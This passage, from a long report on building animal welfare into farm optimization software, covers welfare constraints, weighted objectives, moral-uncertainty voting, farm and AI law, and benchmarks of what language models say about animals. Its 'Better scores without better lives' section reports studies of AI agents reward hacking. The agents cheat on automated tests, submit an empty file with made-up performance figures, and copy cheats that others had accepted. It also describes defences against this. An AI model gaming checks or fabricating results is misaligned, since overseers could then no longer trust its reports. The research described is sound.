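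Sheep farms showed a clearer conflict. In *Impacts of labour on interactions*, Vosough Ahmadi, Dwyer and colleagues (2010) scored welfare on 20 British farms, estimated how much labour each score required, and added that labour to a program that maximized the farm's margin. On the farms as they were run, welfare scores were not significantly related to margins. But reaching the best score often meant a smaller flock and a lower margin. Both results fit McInerney's curve if some of the farms had not reached the point where welfare and productivity conflict.

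Limits have two predictable weaknesses. First, the software goes right up to them. With a cap of 11 animals per square metre in the density example, the farm keeps 11, although going down to 10 would cost it only another 2.6 percent of its profit. Second, limits protect only what somebody thought to list, and the software then seeks profit at the expense of whatever has no limit, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts.

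A limit can also be impossible to keep. *HeatSense*, from Wageningen University and Research, reports that a poultry house's full cooling capacity was too small for the summer heat. If the rule were never to exceed 25°C, no setting would be permissible on days that hot, and the software would need instructions about which limit to break first.

The type of software also matters. *Intelligent Control and Robotic for Precision Livestock Farming* (Sun, 2025) compares two common methods. Model predictive control simulates what will happen in the barn and picks the best sequence of actions, so it handles constraints easily but depends on a good model. Reinforcement learning finds actions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. It adapts better but has trouble with constraints. In tests of a manure-cleaning robot for dairy barns, a standard reinforcement learning method often drove the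 robot into cows. With a version that ruled out unsafe moves, the robot avoided hitting cows but followed them around and sometimes got stuck. Sun's team then used a method that pursued several objectives at once, and the robot reached its target without collisions.

### A welfare term in the objective

A developer can instead subtract a penalty for poor welfare from profit. This requires a welfare indicator, a weight that converts it into the same units as profit, and, if the animals may not be sentient, a probability that they are. Breeders can do the same by giving welfare a weight in the selection index, as *Selection index theory for populations under directional and stabilizing selection* describes.

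The Wageningen engineers used a weighted penalty to control ventilation and cooling in a poultry house at Arcen, in the Netherlands. The controller's reward falls as the indoor temperature moves away from its target and as the house uses more energy and evaporative cooling. They tested the controller in simulation on conditions from the second half of July 2019, with a comfort range of 16 to 25°C. In earlier tests, running everything at full power had protected the birds best but used a lot of energy. Sun reports that the learned controller best balanced heat stress and energy use.

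The "best balance" depends on the weights. A controller that saves electricity by letting hens get hotter looks good only if electricity has a high weight. Sun also describes a controller for a house of 88 sows in Guangdong, which penalizes energy use and deviations in temperature and humidity. The only aspect of welfare that either system counts is comfortable air, which farms have reason to provide anyway.

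The density example shows what happens when a penalty conflicts with profit. The farm earns *d*(2 − 0.08*d*) euros per square metre from *d* animals. Suppose that, if the animals are sentient, each extra animal beyond eight per square metre makes every animal there worse off by an amount that society values at 10 cents. With a probability of sentience *p*, the objective above *d* = 8 becomes

*V(d)* = *d*(2 − 0.08*d*) − *p* × 0.1 × *d*(*d* − 8).

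Setting the slope to zero gives

*d* = (2 + 0.8*p*) / (0.16 + 0.2*p*),

as long as the answer is at least 8. Below 8, more room brings no further benefit in this example, so the density stays at 8 however high *p* goes.

| Probability of sentience | Best density | Profit per m² | Profit lost | Crowding harm avoided, if sentient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | €12.50 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 10.8 | €12.27 | 2% | 46% |
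| 0.5 | 9.23 | €11.64 | 7% | 80% |
| 0.9 or more | 8 | €10.88 | 13% | 100% |

The first improvements are cheap because profit is nearly flat at its peak. The lost profit is 0.08 × (12.5 − *d*)², so it grows with the square of the distance from the peak. Reducing *d* from 12.5 to 11.5 costs 8 cents and avoids €1.60 of harm, while reducing it from 9 to 8 costs 64 cents and avoids only 90 cents of harm. Even someone who thinks the animals probably feel nothing therefore has a reason to reduce *d* slightly below 12.5.

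This holds for any smooth peak, not just for these invented numbers, unless a legal cap keeps the farm below the peak, where profit is still rising. With a cap of 10, going down to 9 would cost 48 cents. After subtracting the 8-euro building cost from the earlier example, the three lower densities in the table would cut the remaining profit by 5, 19 and 36 percent.

A weighted term's result depends on the market, which is a weakness a cap doesn't have. If the margin on every animal doubled, the best density at *p* = 0.5 would rise from 9.2 to 10.5, although nothing about the animals had changed. Adding up several welfare indicators also lets an improvement in one offset harm in another, so clean air could make up for leg problems. *Multiobjective feed formulation for pig* similarly found that one way of scaling environmental impacts allowed some to get worse as long as others improved enough.

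### One number or several?

Entering *p* = 0.5 can mean that every adviser thinks there is an even chance that the animals feel, or that half are sure they do and half are sure they don't. The software gives the same result in both cases, 9.2 animals per square metre. In the second case, nobody on the panel thinks 9.2 is right, and a manager who saw only the result wouldn't know that the advisers disagreed.

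Averaging is worse for the weight, where estimates can differ by factors of ten. If *p* stays at 0.5 and three advisers value each step of crowding at 1 cent, 10 cents and 1 euro, their best densities are 12, 9.2 and 8. Their average weight is 37 cents, which gives a density of 8, the same as the 1 euro weight alone, so the two lower estimates have little effect. *AI for One Welfare* points out that measurement errors also add up when software combines several welfare indicators.

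Running the optimizer under several scenarios gives the manager more information. At the 10-cent weight, a farm that keeps 12.5 animals per square metre falls €4.01 short of the best possible result if the animals turn out to be sentient. A farm that keeps 8 falls €1.62 short if they turn out not to be. At about 9.7, the shortfall is at most 65 cents either way. A cautious manager might choose 9.7 to limit the largest possible shortfall, which doesn't require agreeing on a probability. The flaw in this rule is that it gives a one-in-a-million chance of sentience as much influence as an even chance. It makes most sense when people disagree about the probability but nobody can dismiss either possibility.

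A developer should also estimate the costs as a range. *Assessing Animal Welfare and Farm Profitability in Cow-Calf Operations* simulates how giving cattle more space affects profit on a typical Swedish farm. The developer could run a similar simulation for each scenario about the animals.

### Showing a person the best trade-offs

A Pareto front is the set of options for which no objective can improve without another getting worse. In the density example, the front runs from 8 to 12.5 animals per square metre. Densities above 12.5 earn less and crowd the animals more, while densities below 8 earn less and give the animals space they don't need. To find the front, the software needs a measure of each objective, but no weights or probability of sentience. It discards the options outside the front, and whoever chooses from the rest makes the uncertain judgement.

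*A Many-Objective Optimization Approach for Weight Gain and Animal Welfare* (Jimenez, García and Aguilar, 2024) uses this method to decide where cattle should graze. Its six objectives cover weight gain, walking distance and welfare. A genetic algorithm searches for the best trade-offs by repeatedly combining and altering good solutions. In a 90-day simulation, the cattle gained up to 36.7 kilograms each on average, significantly more than under traditional rotation, and also had better welfare.

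This is the best published example of optimization improving welfare and output together, but the comparison was with an unoptimized traditional method, so it doesn't show that the last kilogram of weight gain does the cattle no harm. The simulation also can't show whether real cattle would be better off. The work still has a different aim from an earlier dissertation, García's *Precision Agriculture for Grazing and Animal Health Management* (2023), which included a grazing model that maximized weight gain. According to *Modelling Farm Animal Welfare*, most optimization research on farm welfare has focused on money. Its example is a program that calculates when replacing a dairy cow is most profitable, given how common lameness, infertility and udder infections are.

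A front can offer a person too many options. *Strategic land reallocation enhances carbon sequestration and biodiversity protection*, a study of British land use with three objectives, tried 231 combinations of weights, in steps of 5 percent. The researchers avoided smaller steps partly because people couldn't have explored the results. With six objectives, steps of the same size would give 53,130 combinations. Somebody has to cut these down to a handful, and whoever does so has a lot of influence over the final choice. A weighted sum can also miss some of the front. In the pig feed study, only a method that optimized one goal while setting limits on the other found all the best trade-offs.

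In *The shape of welfare*, the philosopher Ian Werkheiser proposes showing different kinds of welfare on a radar chart, with one axis for each. He prefers this to a report card because the latter suggests that a farm could get full marks in everything, even though some kinds of welfare conflict. He mainly intends the chart for shoppers, but a farm manager could also use it.

The area of a shape on a radar chart depends on the order of the axes, so a bigger shape doesn't always mean better welfare. For larvae, the chart could show growth and survival but would have to leave the axis for feelings blank. Leaving it blank is more honest than calculating a total that counts the blank as zero without disclosing it.

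### Voting among ethical theories

Software can also combine ethical theories whose scores have no common unit. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) turned philosophers' ideas about moral uncertainty into working algorithms. Each theory *i* has a credence *C*ᵢ, which is the degree of belief in it, and a function that scores every action. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the expected total score, under theory *i*, of taking action *a* in situation *s* and then following the joint policy.

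To avoid the problem of units, Ecoffet and Lehman want each theory's influence to depend only on its credence, and they tested two ways to do this.

In Nash voting, every theory gets the same budget of votes. At each step it can spend votes for or against any action, and the software multiplies them by the theory's credence and takes the action with the highest total. The theories learn to vote by playing against each other, ideally until none can do better by changing its strategy. In variance voting, the theories have no strategy. The software calculates their votes from their preferences and takes the action with the highest value of

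Σ *C*ᵢ × (*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *μ*ᵢ(*s*)) / *σ*ᵢ,

where *μ*ᵢ(*s*) is the theory's average score across the actions available and *σ*ᵢ is the typical spread of its scores. Dividing by the spread is the rescaling that MacAskill and his co-authors suggest, here applied to a series of decisions.

The experiments used small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit *X* people unless the agent intervenes. The agent chose between a utilitarian theory, which counts all harm, and a deontological one, which counts only harm the agent causes.

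In the basic version, the agent can divert the trolley from *X* people so that it hits one person instead. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence won regardless of *X*, because both theories always used all their votes. *X* began to matter when each run contained two trolley problems, since a theory could then save votes for a more serious case. Under variance voting, *X* mattered even with one trolley problem.

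A second version let the agent compromise by diverting the trolley towards two people, which the utilitarian theory scored at −2 and the deontological theory at −1. The agent could also push a large man onto the track (−1 and −4) or do nothing (−*X* and 0). Nash voting almost never chose the compromise, while variance voting chose it whenever the credences in the two theories were fairly close.

Variance voting failed in a third version, which added a "doomsday" action that both theories rejected. The action scored −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological theory. This widened the spread of the utilitarian scores, which weakened the utilitarian vote on the other actions. As a result, in many cases the agent switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. Nash voting didn't have this problem, but its training was often unstable.

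The same thing can happen on a farm. Suppose a manager can keep 8, 10 or 12.5 chickens per square metre. One theory counts only the profit, and the other subtracts the full harm of crowding from it.

| Density | Only people count | Chickens count too |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.88 | 10.88 |
| 10 | 12.00 | 10.00 |
| 12.5 | 12.50 | 6.88 |

For this single decision, Nash voting would pick 12.5 or 8, depending on which theory had more than half the credence. Variance voting picks the compromise of 10 as long as the credence in the people-only theory is between 24 and 71 percent. But with 65 percent credence in that theory, adding a fourth option of 25 chickens, at which the farm makes no profit, changes the choice from 10 to 12.5. A vendor could therefore change how the optimizer weighs animal welfare by adding an option that is useless to the farm.

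Someone also has to set the credences. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest using the designer's beliefs or a survey of the people affected, and they show how to train an agent so that its owner can change the credences without retraining it. Their experiments use grid worlds, which are far simpler than a barn. Voting doesn't deal with uncertainty about sentience. If the farm raised larvae instead of chickens, the designer would still need a value for *p* to work out how the second theory would vote.

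### When to ask, and when to find out more

Software that can't settle a question can leave it to a person or gather more information. To determine whether that would be useful, it needs a range for each unknown and a test of whether the best setting changes within that range. In the density example, the best setting is 8 for any probability of sentience from 0.9 up, so there is no reason to distinguish 0.92 from 0.97. The best setting does change between 0.2 and 0.5, so a more precise estimate could help there.

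The same formula gives the value of learning whether the animals are sentient. At *p* = 0.5, the best density is 9.2, and the expected value of the objective is €11.08 per square metre. If the manager could learn the truth before choosing a density, she would choose 12.5 half the time and 8 the other half, for an average of €11.69. The information is therefore worth up to 61 cents per square metre. At *p* = 0.95 it is worth only 8 cents, because she would almost certainly choose 8 anyway.

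On a farm of 10,000 square metres, 61 cents per square metre comes to about €6,100 for each batch of animals. This wouldn't pay for much research on insect sentience, and no experiment would be certain to give a definite answer. An industry with thousands of barns would have far more reason to pay for it than any single farm. But a farm could afford to study simpler questions, such as whether crowding or hunger makes larvae smaller. It could vary density and feed separately across pans of larvae and record growth, deaths and escapes. To limit the risk to the larvae, it could stay within densities that farms already use.

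How software uses a person's advice can matter as much as whether the advice is right. In the closest test, *Grower-in-the-Loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Greenhouse Climate Control* (2025) gave a greenhouse controller imperfect advice from growers. Profit rose by 8.4 and 6.8 percent with two methods in which the advice influenced the choice of action, but fell by 9.4 percent when the advice changed the reward. One likely reason is that bad advice teaches the software the wrong goal when it changes the reward, instead of spoiling a single action. On an animal farm, this favours letting workers override a setting rather than training the objective on their ratings.

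Deferring to a person works only if that person has information the software lacks. A good stockman can see that hens are panting, but has no special insight into whether larvae feel. Some decisions also can't wait for a reply. If a container of larvae is heating up towards the temperature at which they thrash, the software should cool it before requesting a decision. A system that defers therefore needs a safe default, which somebody has to choose in advance, much like a fixed limit.

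### Better scores without better lives

All these designs rely on measurements, and an optimizer may improve a measurement without helping the animals. Suppose the objective penalizes agitation, which a camera estimates from how much the birds move. Dimming the lights would improve the score, because chickens move less in the dark, even if the birds were no calmer and walked less than was good for their legs. Rewarding movement instead could lead the software to keep hungry or frightened birds moving.

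Culling can have a similar effect. If 100 birds in a flock of 1,000 are lame and the farm kills 60 of them, recorded lameness falls from 10 percent to 4.3 percent, although no surviving bird walks any better. If the objective counts only living birds, the score improves whether lame birds recover or die. The software can produce this result without intending it, by trying different settings and keeping the ones that score well. Banning culling would be a bad solution, because killing a bird in severe pain may be the kindest choice.

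AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using tools, can go further and interfere with the scoring. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by an AI safety institute, reports that agents often cheat on automated tests of their work, sometimes despite instructions not to. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models realistic data and coding tasks that they could complete honestly. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one run, DeepSeek's model found that the checker never opened the required file, so it submitted an empty one along with made-up performance figures. An agent that writes a farm's welfare reports would have similar opportunities to cheat.

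Newer models cheat too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Of the agents working alone in the first experiment, 7 percent cheated, compared with 94 percent of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. When an AI reviewer checked the work, it caught 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the shared record, nearly always marked as rejected. Models differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

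All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, so the percentages don't carry over to farms. But the set-up resembles a company whose farms share software and copy whatever scores best. If one site's agent found that dim light improved the welfare score and the system accepted it, other sites could quickly copy the trick.

Removing the opportunity to cheat was the most effective fix in these experiments. Thaman cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent by making the scoring harder to exploit, for example by hiding files that contained answers, and the models completed just as many tasks. A farm could likewise prevent its optimizer from editing sensor records, moving cameras or changing alarm thresholds, and restrict the lights to a set range. It could also count every bird that was lame when culled as a case of lameness. Warnings also helped: in one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater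 led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning from an honest agent and 2 after a second.

Farms should also keep some indicators out of the objective. If the software optimizes a camera's gait score, a vet can separately examine birds' feet and legs at slaughter. If the score rises but the feet and legs don't improve, that would suggest the software has found a loophole. The US standards agency NIST (2025) similarly notes that a test of an AI model may no longer measure what its designers intended once the model finds an unintended solution. Engineers must not keep adjusting the software until the vet's inspections look good, because that would make the inspections part of the objective.

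Audits don't need to be large. Suppose the software reports that 3 percent of a flock is lame when the true share is 10 percent. If an auditor examines 100 birds chosen at random, the chance of finding three or fewer lame ones is less than 1 percent. The selection has to be random because lame birds are the easiest to catch, and the visits should be unannounced.

Larvae are harder to audit because nobody has an independent measure of how they feel. An auditor can still check a container's temperature, weigh its contents and count the dead before other larvae eat them. Until researchers validate some behavioural signs of welfare, an insect farm would probably do better to give its optimizer firm limits on heat and crowding than to have it maximize a score for how content the larvae look.

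## Do the law and AI developers' own rules require it?

Farm welfare law sets limits, but it doesn't require anyone to include animal welfare in an AI's objective. In the European Union, Britain, the United States and China, a farm may set its software to maximize only profit, as long as the farm stays within whatever limits apply. Those limits bind the person who keeps the animals, so a farmer who lets an optimizer run the ventilation is still responsible for the air quality.

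### Limits for pigs and chickens

The EU has the most detailed limits of the four. Its 1998 general directive on farmed animals requires keepers to take all reasonable steps to ensure welfare and prevent unnecessary suffering. Some of its rules apply readily to automated barns. Equipment that the animals' health depends on must be inspected at least once a day, and a building that relies on artificial ventilation must have a backup system and an alarm. A separate directive requires farms to give pigs material such as straw to root in and chew.

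The 2007 directive on broilers comes closest to the constraints in an optimizer. The basic limit is 33 kilograms of chicken per square metre. A farm may go up to 39 if it keeps ammonia to 20 parts per million or less and meets limits on carbon dioxide, heat and humidity. It may go up to 42 if, among other conditions, at least seven flocks in a row had a mortality below

1% + 0.06% × age at slaughter in days.

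For birds slaughtered at 42 days, the mortality threshold is 3.52 percent, so a flock with the Dutch conventional average of 3.2 percent would pass. Culled birds count as deaths, so a farm can't improve its figure by killing sick birds early. A farm that meets the threshold can raise about 8 percent more chicken in the same house, which gives profit-maximizing software a strong incentive to keep chickens alive but leaves each bird less space.

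The law does much less to limit breeding. The 1998 directive allows farms to keep an animal only if, given its genes, it can reasonably be expected to live there without harm to its health or welfare. On a strict reading, this could rule out the fastest-growing broilers. The charity Humane League UK based a lawsuit on England's version of the rule, but the Court of Appeal dismissed the case in 2024, and farms still raise these birds.

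Britain kept most of the EU's rules when it left. The Animal Welfare Act 2006 also makes it an offence to cause unnecessary suffering and requires keepers to meet five needs: a suitable environment, a suitable diet, normal behaviour, company or solitude as the animal requires, and protection from pain, injury and disease. These needs cover all three conceptions of welfare. But keepers have to meet them only as far as "good practice" requires, so an industry's habits influence its legal duties. In a letter to ministers, The Animal Law Foundation (2026) and other animal groups argued that the Act has improved many animals' lives but has not reached its full potential.

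US federal law hardly regulates how animals are treated on farms. The Animal Welfare Act excludes animals raised for food, and the federal slaughter law covers pigs and cattle but not chickens. Some states go further. California's Proposition 12, which voters passed in 2018, set minimum space requirements for hens, breeding sows and veal calves. The requirements apply to any farm that sells eggs, pork or veal in California, even if the farm is elsewhere.

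China has no national animal welfare statute. Its Animal Husbandry Law, revised in 2022, requires farms to give their animals suitable conditions for living, growing and breeding, but it sets no minimum space and doesn't require material for pigs to root in. Muyuan's control systems therefore face far fewer welfare limits than the same systems would in Denmark.

### Where fish, shrimps and insects stand

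Protection gets thinner as the animals get less like us.

| | Pigs and chickens | Fish | Crabs and shrimps | Insects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Detailed rules | General duty only | None | None |
| UK | Detailed rules | General duty only | Some rules on killing | Perhaps some rules on killing |
| US (federal) | Slaughter and transport of pigs, but not chickens | None | None | None |
| China | General duty to provide suitable conditions | None | None | Production rules for bees and silkworms |

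The EU's 1998 directive explicitly excludes invertebrates. EU feed-safety law treats insects raised for feed as farmed animals, and so forbids feeding them manure or kitchen waste, but its purpose is to protect whoever eats them. Belluco, Bertola and colleagues (2023), in *Insects and Public Health*, point out that insect farms have no real slaughtering phase, which makes food inspection harder. Welfare rules written for abattoirs would also be harder to apply for the same reason. Norway is a partial exception in Europe, because its Animal Welfare Act covers honeybees and decapods, the group of crustaceans that includes crabs, lobsters and shrimps.

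British law is especially inconsistent about what counts as an animal. The Animal Sentience Committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’*, from January 2026, compares the definitions in ten sets of rules. Crickets count as animals in zoos under the Zoo Licensing Act, but not on farms under the Animal Welfare Act. The regulations on farmed animals leave out fish, although the Animal Welfare Act includes them.

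One of the ten might already apply to insect farms. The 2015 regulations on killing animals forbid avoidable pain, distress or suffering, and the committee reads that ban as covering invertebrates but does not say which ones. If it covers insects, a farm that used the coarse grinder plate when a fine one was available might be causing avoidable suffering. But a prosecutor would first have to show that larvae can suffer, and the committee notes that there is no guidance on what avoidable suffering means for any invertebrate.

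Ministers could extend the Animal Welfare Act to insects by regulation, without a new act of Parliament. That might still not protect most farmed insects, because farms kill nearly all of their flies and mealworms as larvae, and the committee summarizes the Act as excluding "foetal and larval forms". But the Act's own wording is "foetal or embryonic", and a black soldier fly larva that crawls and feeds is hard to describe as an embryo. Ministers would need to settle in the regulation whether the Act covers larvae.

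### The Sentience Act and the open letter

The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognizes all vertebrates other than humans as sentient, along with decapods and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid. Parliament added decapods and cephalopods after Birch's team reported on them. The Act places no duty on anyone who keeps these animals. It set up the Animal Sentience Committee, which examines whether ministers have properly considered how their policies affect animals' welfare.

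The committee can't overrule ministers, though it can embarrass them. Ministers must answer its formal reports in Parliament within three months, as the UK government (2026) noted when it responded to a report on a bill about dogs that attack livestock. The committee can consider a shrimp farm's feeding software only if a government policy promotes or regulates it.

In its January opinion, the committee recommended using the Sentience Act's definition throughout animal law and setting up clear processes for reviewing new evidence. It mentioned insects and their developmental stages as a growing subject of debate. But the government had no duty to respond because the opinion was not a formal report, as the Animal Sentience Committee (2026) told the chair of the House of Commons environment committee in February.

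On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and professionals published an open letter to two ministers supporting both recommendations (reproduced in Veit 2026, *Breaking News*). The first signatory listed is Andrew Crump, who co-wrote the 2022 review of insect pain. The signatories first ask that the other welfare laws protect animals recognized as sentient. The law on experiments currently covers octopuses, but the Animal Welfare Act does not. Neither law covers crabs and shrimps, although the rules on killing do.

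This request would change what an optimizer may do on a British shrimp farm, because the farm would have to meet the five needs, but it would not affect insect farms. The second request could matter more for insects. Ministers can already add animals to the Sentience Act, but no standing process determines when they should consider it. In its welfare strategy for England, published in December 2025, the government promises to use expert advice but does not explain how officials will identify or review new evidence of sentience.

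The letter asks for a process rather than for insects to be added, which makes it easy to support, but it leaves open the hardest part, how much evidence should trigger a review. Any threshold on Birch's criteria low enough to include crabs would also include adult flies, though the case for larvae is less clear. Since the Sentience Act binds only ministers, even a successful review would not limit how a farm keeps its larvae until the other laws were amended too.

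### European rules on AI

None of the duties in the EU AI Act of 2024 concerns animal welfare. The Act aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, as well as democracy, the rule of law and the environment. Its strictest rules apply to listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and the list doesn't include managing a barn. A feeding robot could still count as high-risk if AI controls one of its safety functions, but those rules are meant to keep the machine from injuring workers.

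In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice to help companies that make large general-purpose AI models comply with the Act. The code mentions animals indirectly. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* reports that it lists "risk to non-human welfare" as something these companies should consider, and calls this a meaningful foothold for advocates.

The code does little to require developers to weigh animal welfare. Companies can choose whether to sign it. Signatories whose models are powerful enough to pose "systemic" risks must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Non-human welfare is only one of many things to consider when they look for other risks. Under the Act, a systemic risk must also affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.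 A company could therefore comply by considering animals and concluding that its model poses no such risk to them. The code also doesn't apply to a firm that makes only barn controllers.

The European Commission's earlier ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, published in 2019, were more direct, calling on developers to consider the potential impact on "the environment and to animals". In *Human rights bias*, an article for the Vegan Society, Rowley (2020) argues that precision livestock farming contradicts this guidance. Software that picks the most profitable day to kill cows harms them by design, unlike a faulty sensor that leaves them unmilked. The department that published the guidelines was also promoting digital tools for livestock farms at the time.

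Rowley's argument depends on the view that farming and killing animals wrongs them, which the Commission doesn't share. On a welfare view, the guidelines could have led a developer to ask whether a barn controller lets birds get too hot. Rowley's point about the missing follow-through is stronger, though she describes the guidelines as a mandate when they were never binding.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

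AI farm advisers increasingly run on general-purpose language models, so the advice a farmer gets can depend on how a company outside farming trained its model. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave. Neither document governs Alibaba's Qwen, the basis for Muyuan's model, and controllers that only set temperatures usually contain no language model for the documents to govern.

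Under the current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced on 29 October 2026, models should be faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest about what they know and do, help people make their own choices, and act with care. None of these five values mentions animals. Care means attending to the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). "Those affected" could include hens, but the same value includes following professional norms, which on a farm may allow a lot of crowding.

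The Spec is clearer about whose instructions take priority. Its chain of command puts OpenAI's fixed rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds the product, then the user's. In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) described the fixed rules as mostly prohibitions, meant to prevent catastrophic risks, "direct physical harm to people" and lawbreaking, among other things. Models should "honor user requests" unless those requests conflict with a higher-ranked instruction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command essentially unchanged in the new version.

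Suppose a manager lawfully asks for the stocking density that earns the most, and the model calculates 12.5 animals per square metre. The new Spec encourages the model to point out consequences the manager may have overlooked, such as more lameness. But it warns against "substituting its own judgment", so if the manager still wants 12.5, the model should normally help. The developer ranks above the manager and could tell the model to mention animal welfare in every answer or to leave it out.

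The Spec's treatment of side effects may be its easiest basis for considering animal welfare. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a model may have to fill in details its instructions leave open, while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. If a manager asks an agent to cut the heating bill, for example, leaving piglets cold would be a side effect. Mowshowitz notes, however, that OpenAI moved its principle on controlling and communicating side effects from the fixed rules to the level that users can override. Cold piglets also cost the farm money, so this principle would mostly protect animals when protecting them is already profitable.

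According to Faunalytics, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models includes an instruction about not harming non-human animals. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 generally ranks ethical behaviour above helpfulness, so a concern about animals can in principle outweigh what a user wants. But harming animals isn't one of its few absolute prohibitions, which cover things like mass-casualty weapons. Claude is supposed to weigh such harm against other considerations, including the user's autonomy and the business's legitimate reasons for asking.

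The difference reflects how the two companies write rules. *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution*, written in a personal capacity by a member of OpenAI's alignment team, contrasts the Spec, whose principles each have their own level of authority, with a constitution meant to describe what makes Claude what it is. A Claude model therefore has more room to object to the manager's request, and its answer is harder to predict. Neither company requires its model to include animal welfare in a farm optimizer's objective or specifies how much weight to give the welfare of a hen or a larva.

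A published rule also doesn't guarantee that models follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI says its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec, so the only way to find out how a model treats animals is to test it.

### Early tests of what models say about animals

Ghose, Tse and colleagues, including the philosophers Peter Singer and Jeff Sebo, built one of the first such tests in *The Case for Animal-Friendly AI* (2024). The test combined 24 question templates, such as "Is it okay to experiment on dogs?", with 17 animals and 8 perspectives, producing 3,264 answers from each model. The perspectives included the model's default, several ethical theories, public opinion, and the view that animals matter only for their usefulness to people. GPT-4 then gave each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for truthfulness and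 one for how much the answer considered the animal's own point of view.

These are some of the average scores for consideration:

| Perspective | Dogs | Chickens | Pigs | Shrimp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | 92 | 57 | 45 | 23 |
| Utilitarian | 96 | 80 | 82 | 91 |
| Animals matter only for their use | 51 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

When a model answered from the public's perspective, its answers showed four times as much consideration for a dog as for a shrimp, but the gap almost disappeared when it answered as a utilitarian. The models could evidently generate arguments for or against taking shrimp seriously, so an AI adviser's answer would depend heavily on the perspective its developer chose.

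The two models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, are long out of date. The method also had obvious weaknesses, since GPT-4 graded its own answers and its version of a shrimp's point of view came from human writing. Ghose and colleagues presented the results as a trial of the approach, not as conclusions about the models.

AnimalHarmBench, which researchers presented at a conference in 2025, was larger. It combined 1,850 questions from Reddit post titles with 2,500 synthetic ones that paired 50 kinds of animal with 50 situations. Language models judged whether each answer was likely to increase or decrease harm to animals, and the researchers corrected for the judges' tendency to favour their own answers.

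CaML, a group that trains models to be more compassionate, reports in the Faunalytics article that it tried the benchmark and found problems. Some questions were easily recognizable as tests, which changed models' answers. A model could also score well by refusing to help or by repeating the right phrases.

### ANIMA and the gap between concern and advice

CaML built a successor, the ANIMA Benchmark, which grades a model's reasoning on 13 criteria. These include whether the model considers the interests of every animal affected, acknowledges evidence of sentience, avoids favouring familiar or attractive species, considers how many animals are at stake, and offers a less harmful alternative rather than simply refusing. CaML publishes the results on a leaderboard called CompassionBench.

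Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, although its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had scored lowest. CaML attributes the improvement to the constitution's instruction about animals. That is plausible, but other changes between the two versions could also explain it, and nobody has tested the same model with and without the instruction. Some small models scored higher than far more capable ones. Scores fell in languages other than English and when animal welfare conflicted with cultural or religious practices.

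In a separate experiment, CaML added 3,000 synthetic examples to the training of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the model's score rose from 0.555 to 0.723. CaML describes this as going from worst to best, which conflicts with its statements about the two Claude models unless it was comparing different sets of models. The increase still suggests that developers could change this behaviour with little extra training. But the same group wrote the test and the training examples, so part of the gain may come from the model learning what the graders score highly.

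CaML also found that models got nearly perfect scores when given the criteria in advance. It concludes that models already know how to consider animals but don't do so by default. The result shows that a model can pass by addressing a checklist, which was one of CaML's complaints about the older benchmark. Either way, a developer who wants an AI farm adviser to bring up animal welfare can probably get most of the effect by asking for it in the instructions.

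MORU, a companion test to ANIMA, covers humans, aliens and digital minds but no animals. It ranks models in nearly the same order as ANIMA does, which CaML takes as evidence that compassion is one general trait. The rankings could also match because both tests reward the same style of answer, such as listing everyone a decision might affect.

The most relevant finding for farms is that a model's stated concern for animals poorly predicts its advice. According to CaML, nearly any model will say it cares about animals if asked, but most don't bring them up unprompted. Someone who asks how to build a chicken coop may get detailed plans for ventilation and feeding but nothing about what the hens would enjoy. Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* reports the same pattern from a project that tested current models, most of which called animal welfare important when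 asked. The models varied more in how often they recognized that a request involved animals it didn't mention, and most of all in whether they still gave weight to animal welfare when doing so had a real downside or the user pushed back.

The post gives no figures, and Anima International campaigns for animals. But farm decisions usually fall into the last category, because the user has to pay for the kinder setting. A model that praises dust baths when asked about ethics may never mention them to a manager who asks how to raise profit per square metre.

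There seems to be no published benchmark that tests advice on managing a commercial farm, and no published scores for advice about farmed insects. The closest animals to insects in Ghose and colleagues' reported averages are shrimp. A developer therefore can't look up whether a model would warn about an overheating container of larvae for the larvae's sake, or only because dead larvae are lost stock.

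ANIMA and MORU also measure what a model writes, not how it controls a feeder or ventilation system. An agent that discussed the hens' interests thoughtfully and then set the density to 12.5 could still do well on many of ANIMA's criteria.

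## Should the software weigh welfare, or the people who run the farm?

Neither the law nor AI developers' rules require farm software to weigh animals' welfare, so people are still arguing about whether it should. Some want welfare built into the software, while others would leave it to farmers. Some animal advocates think nobody should build these systems for intensive farms.

### The case for building welfare in

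The argument has four premises:

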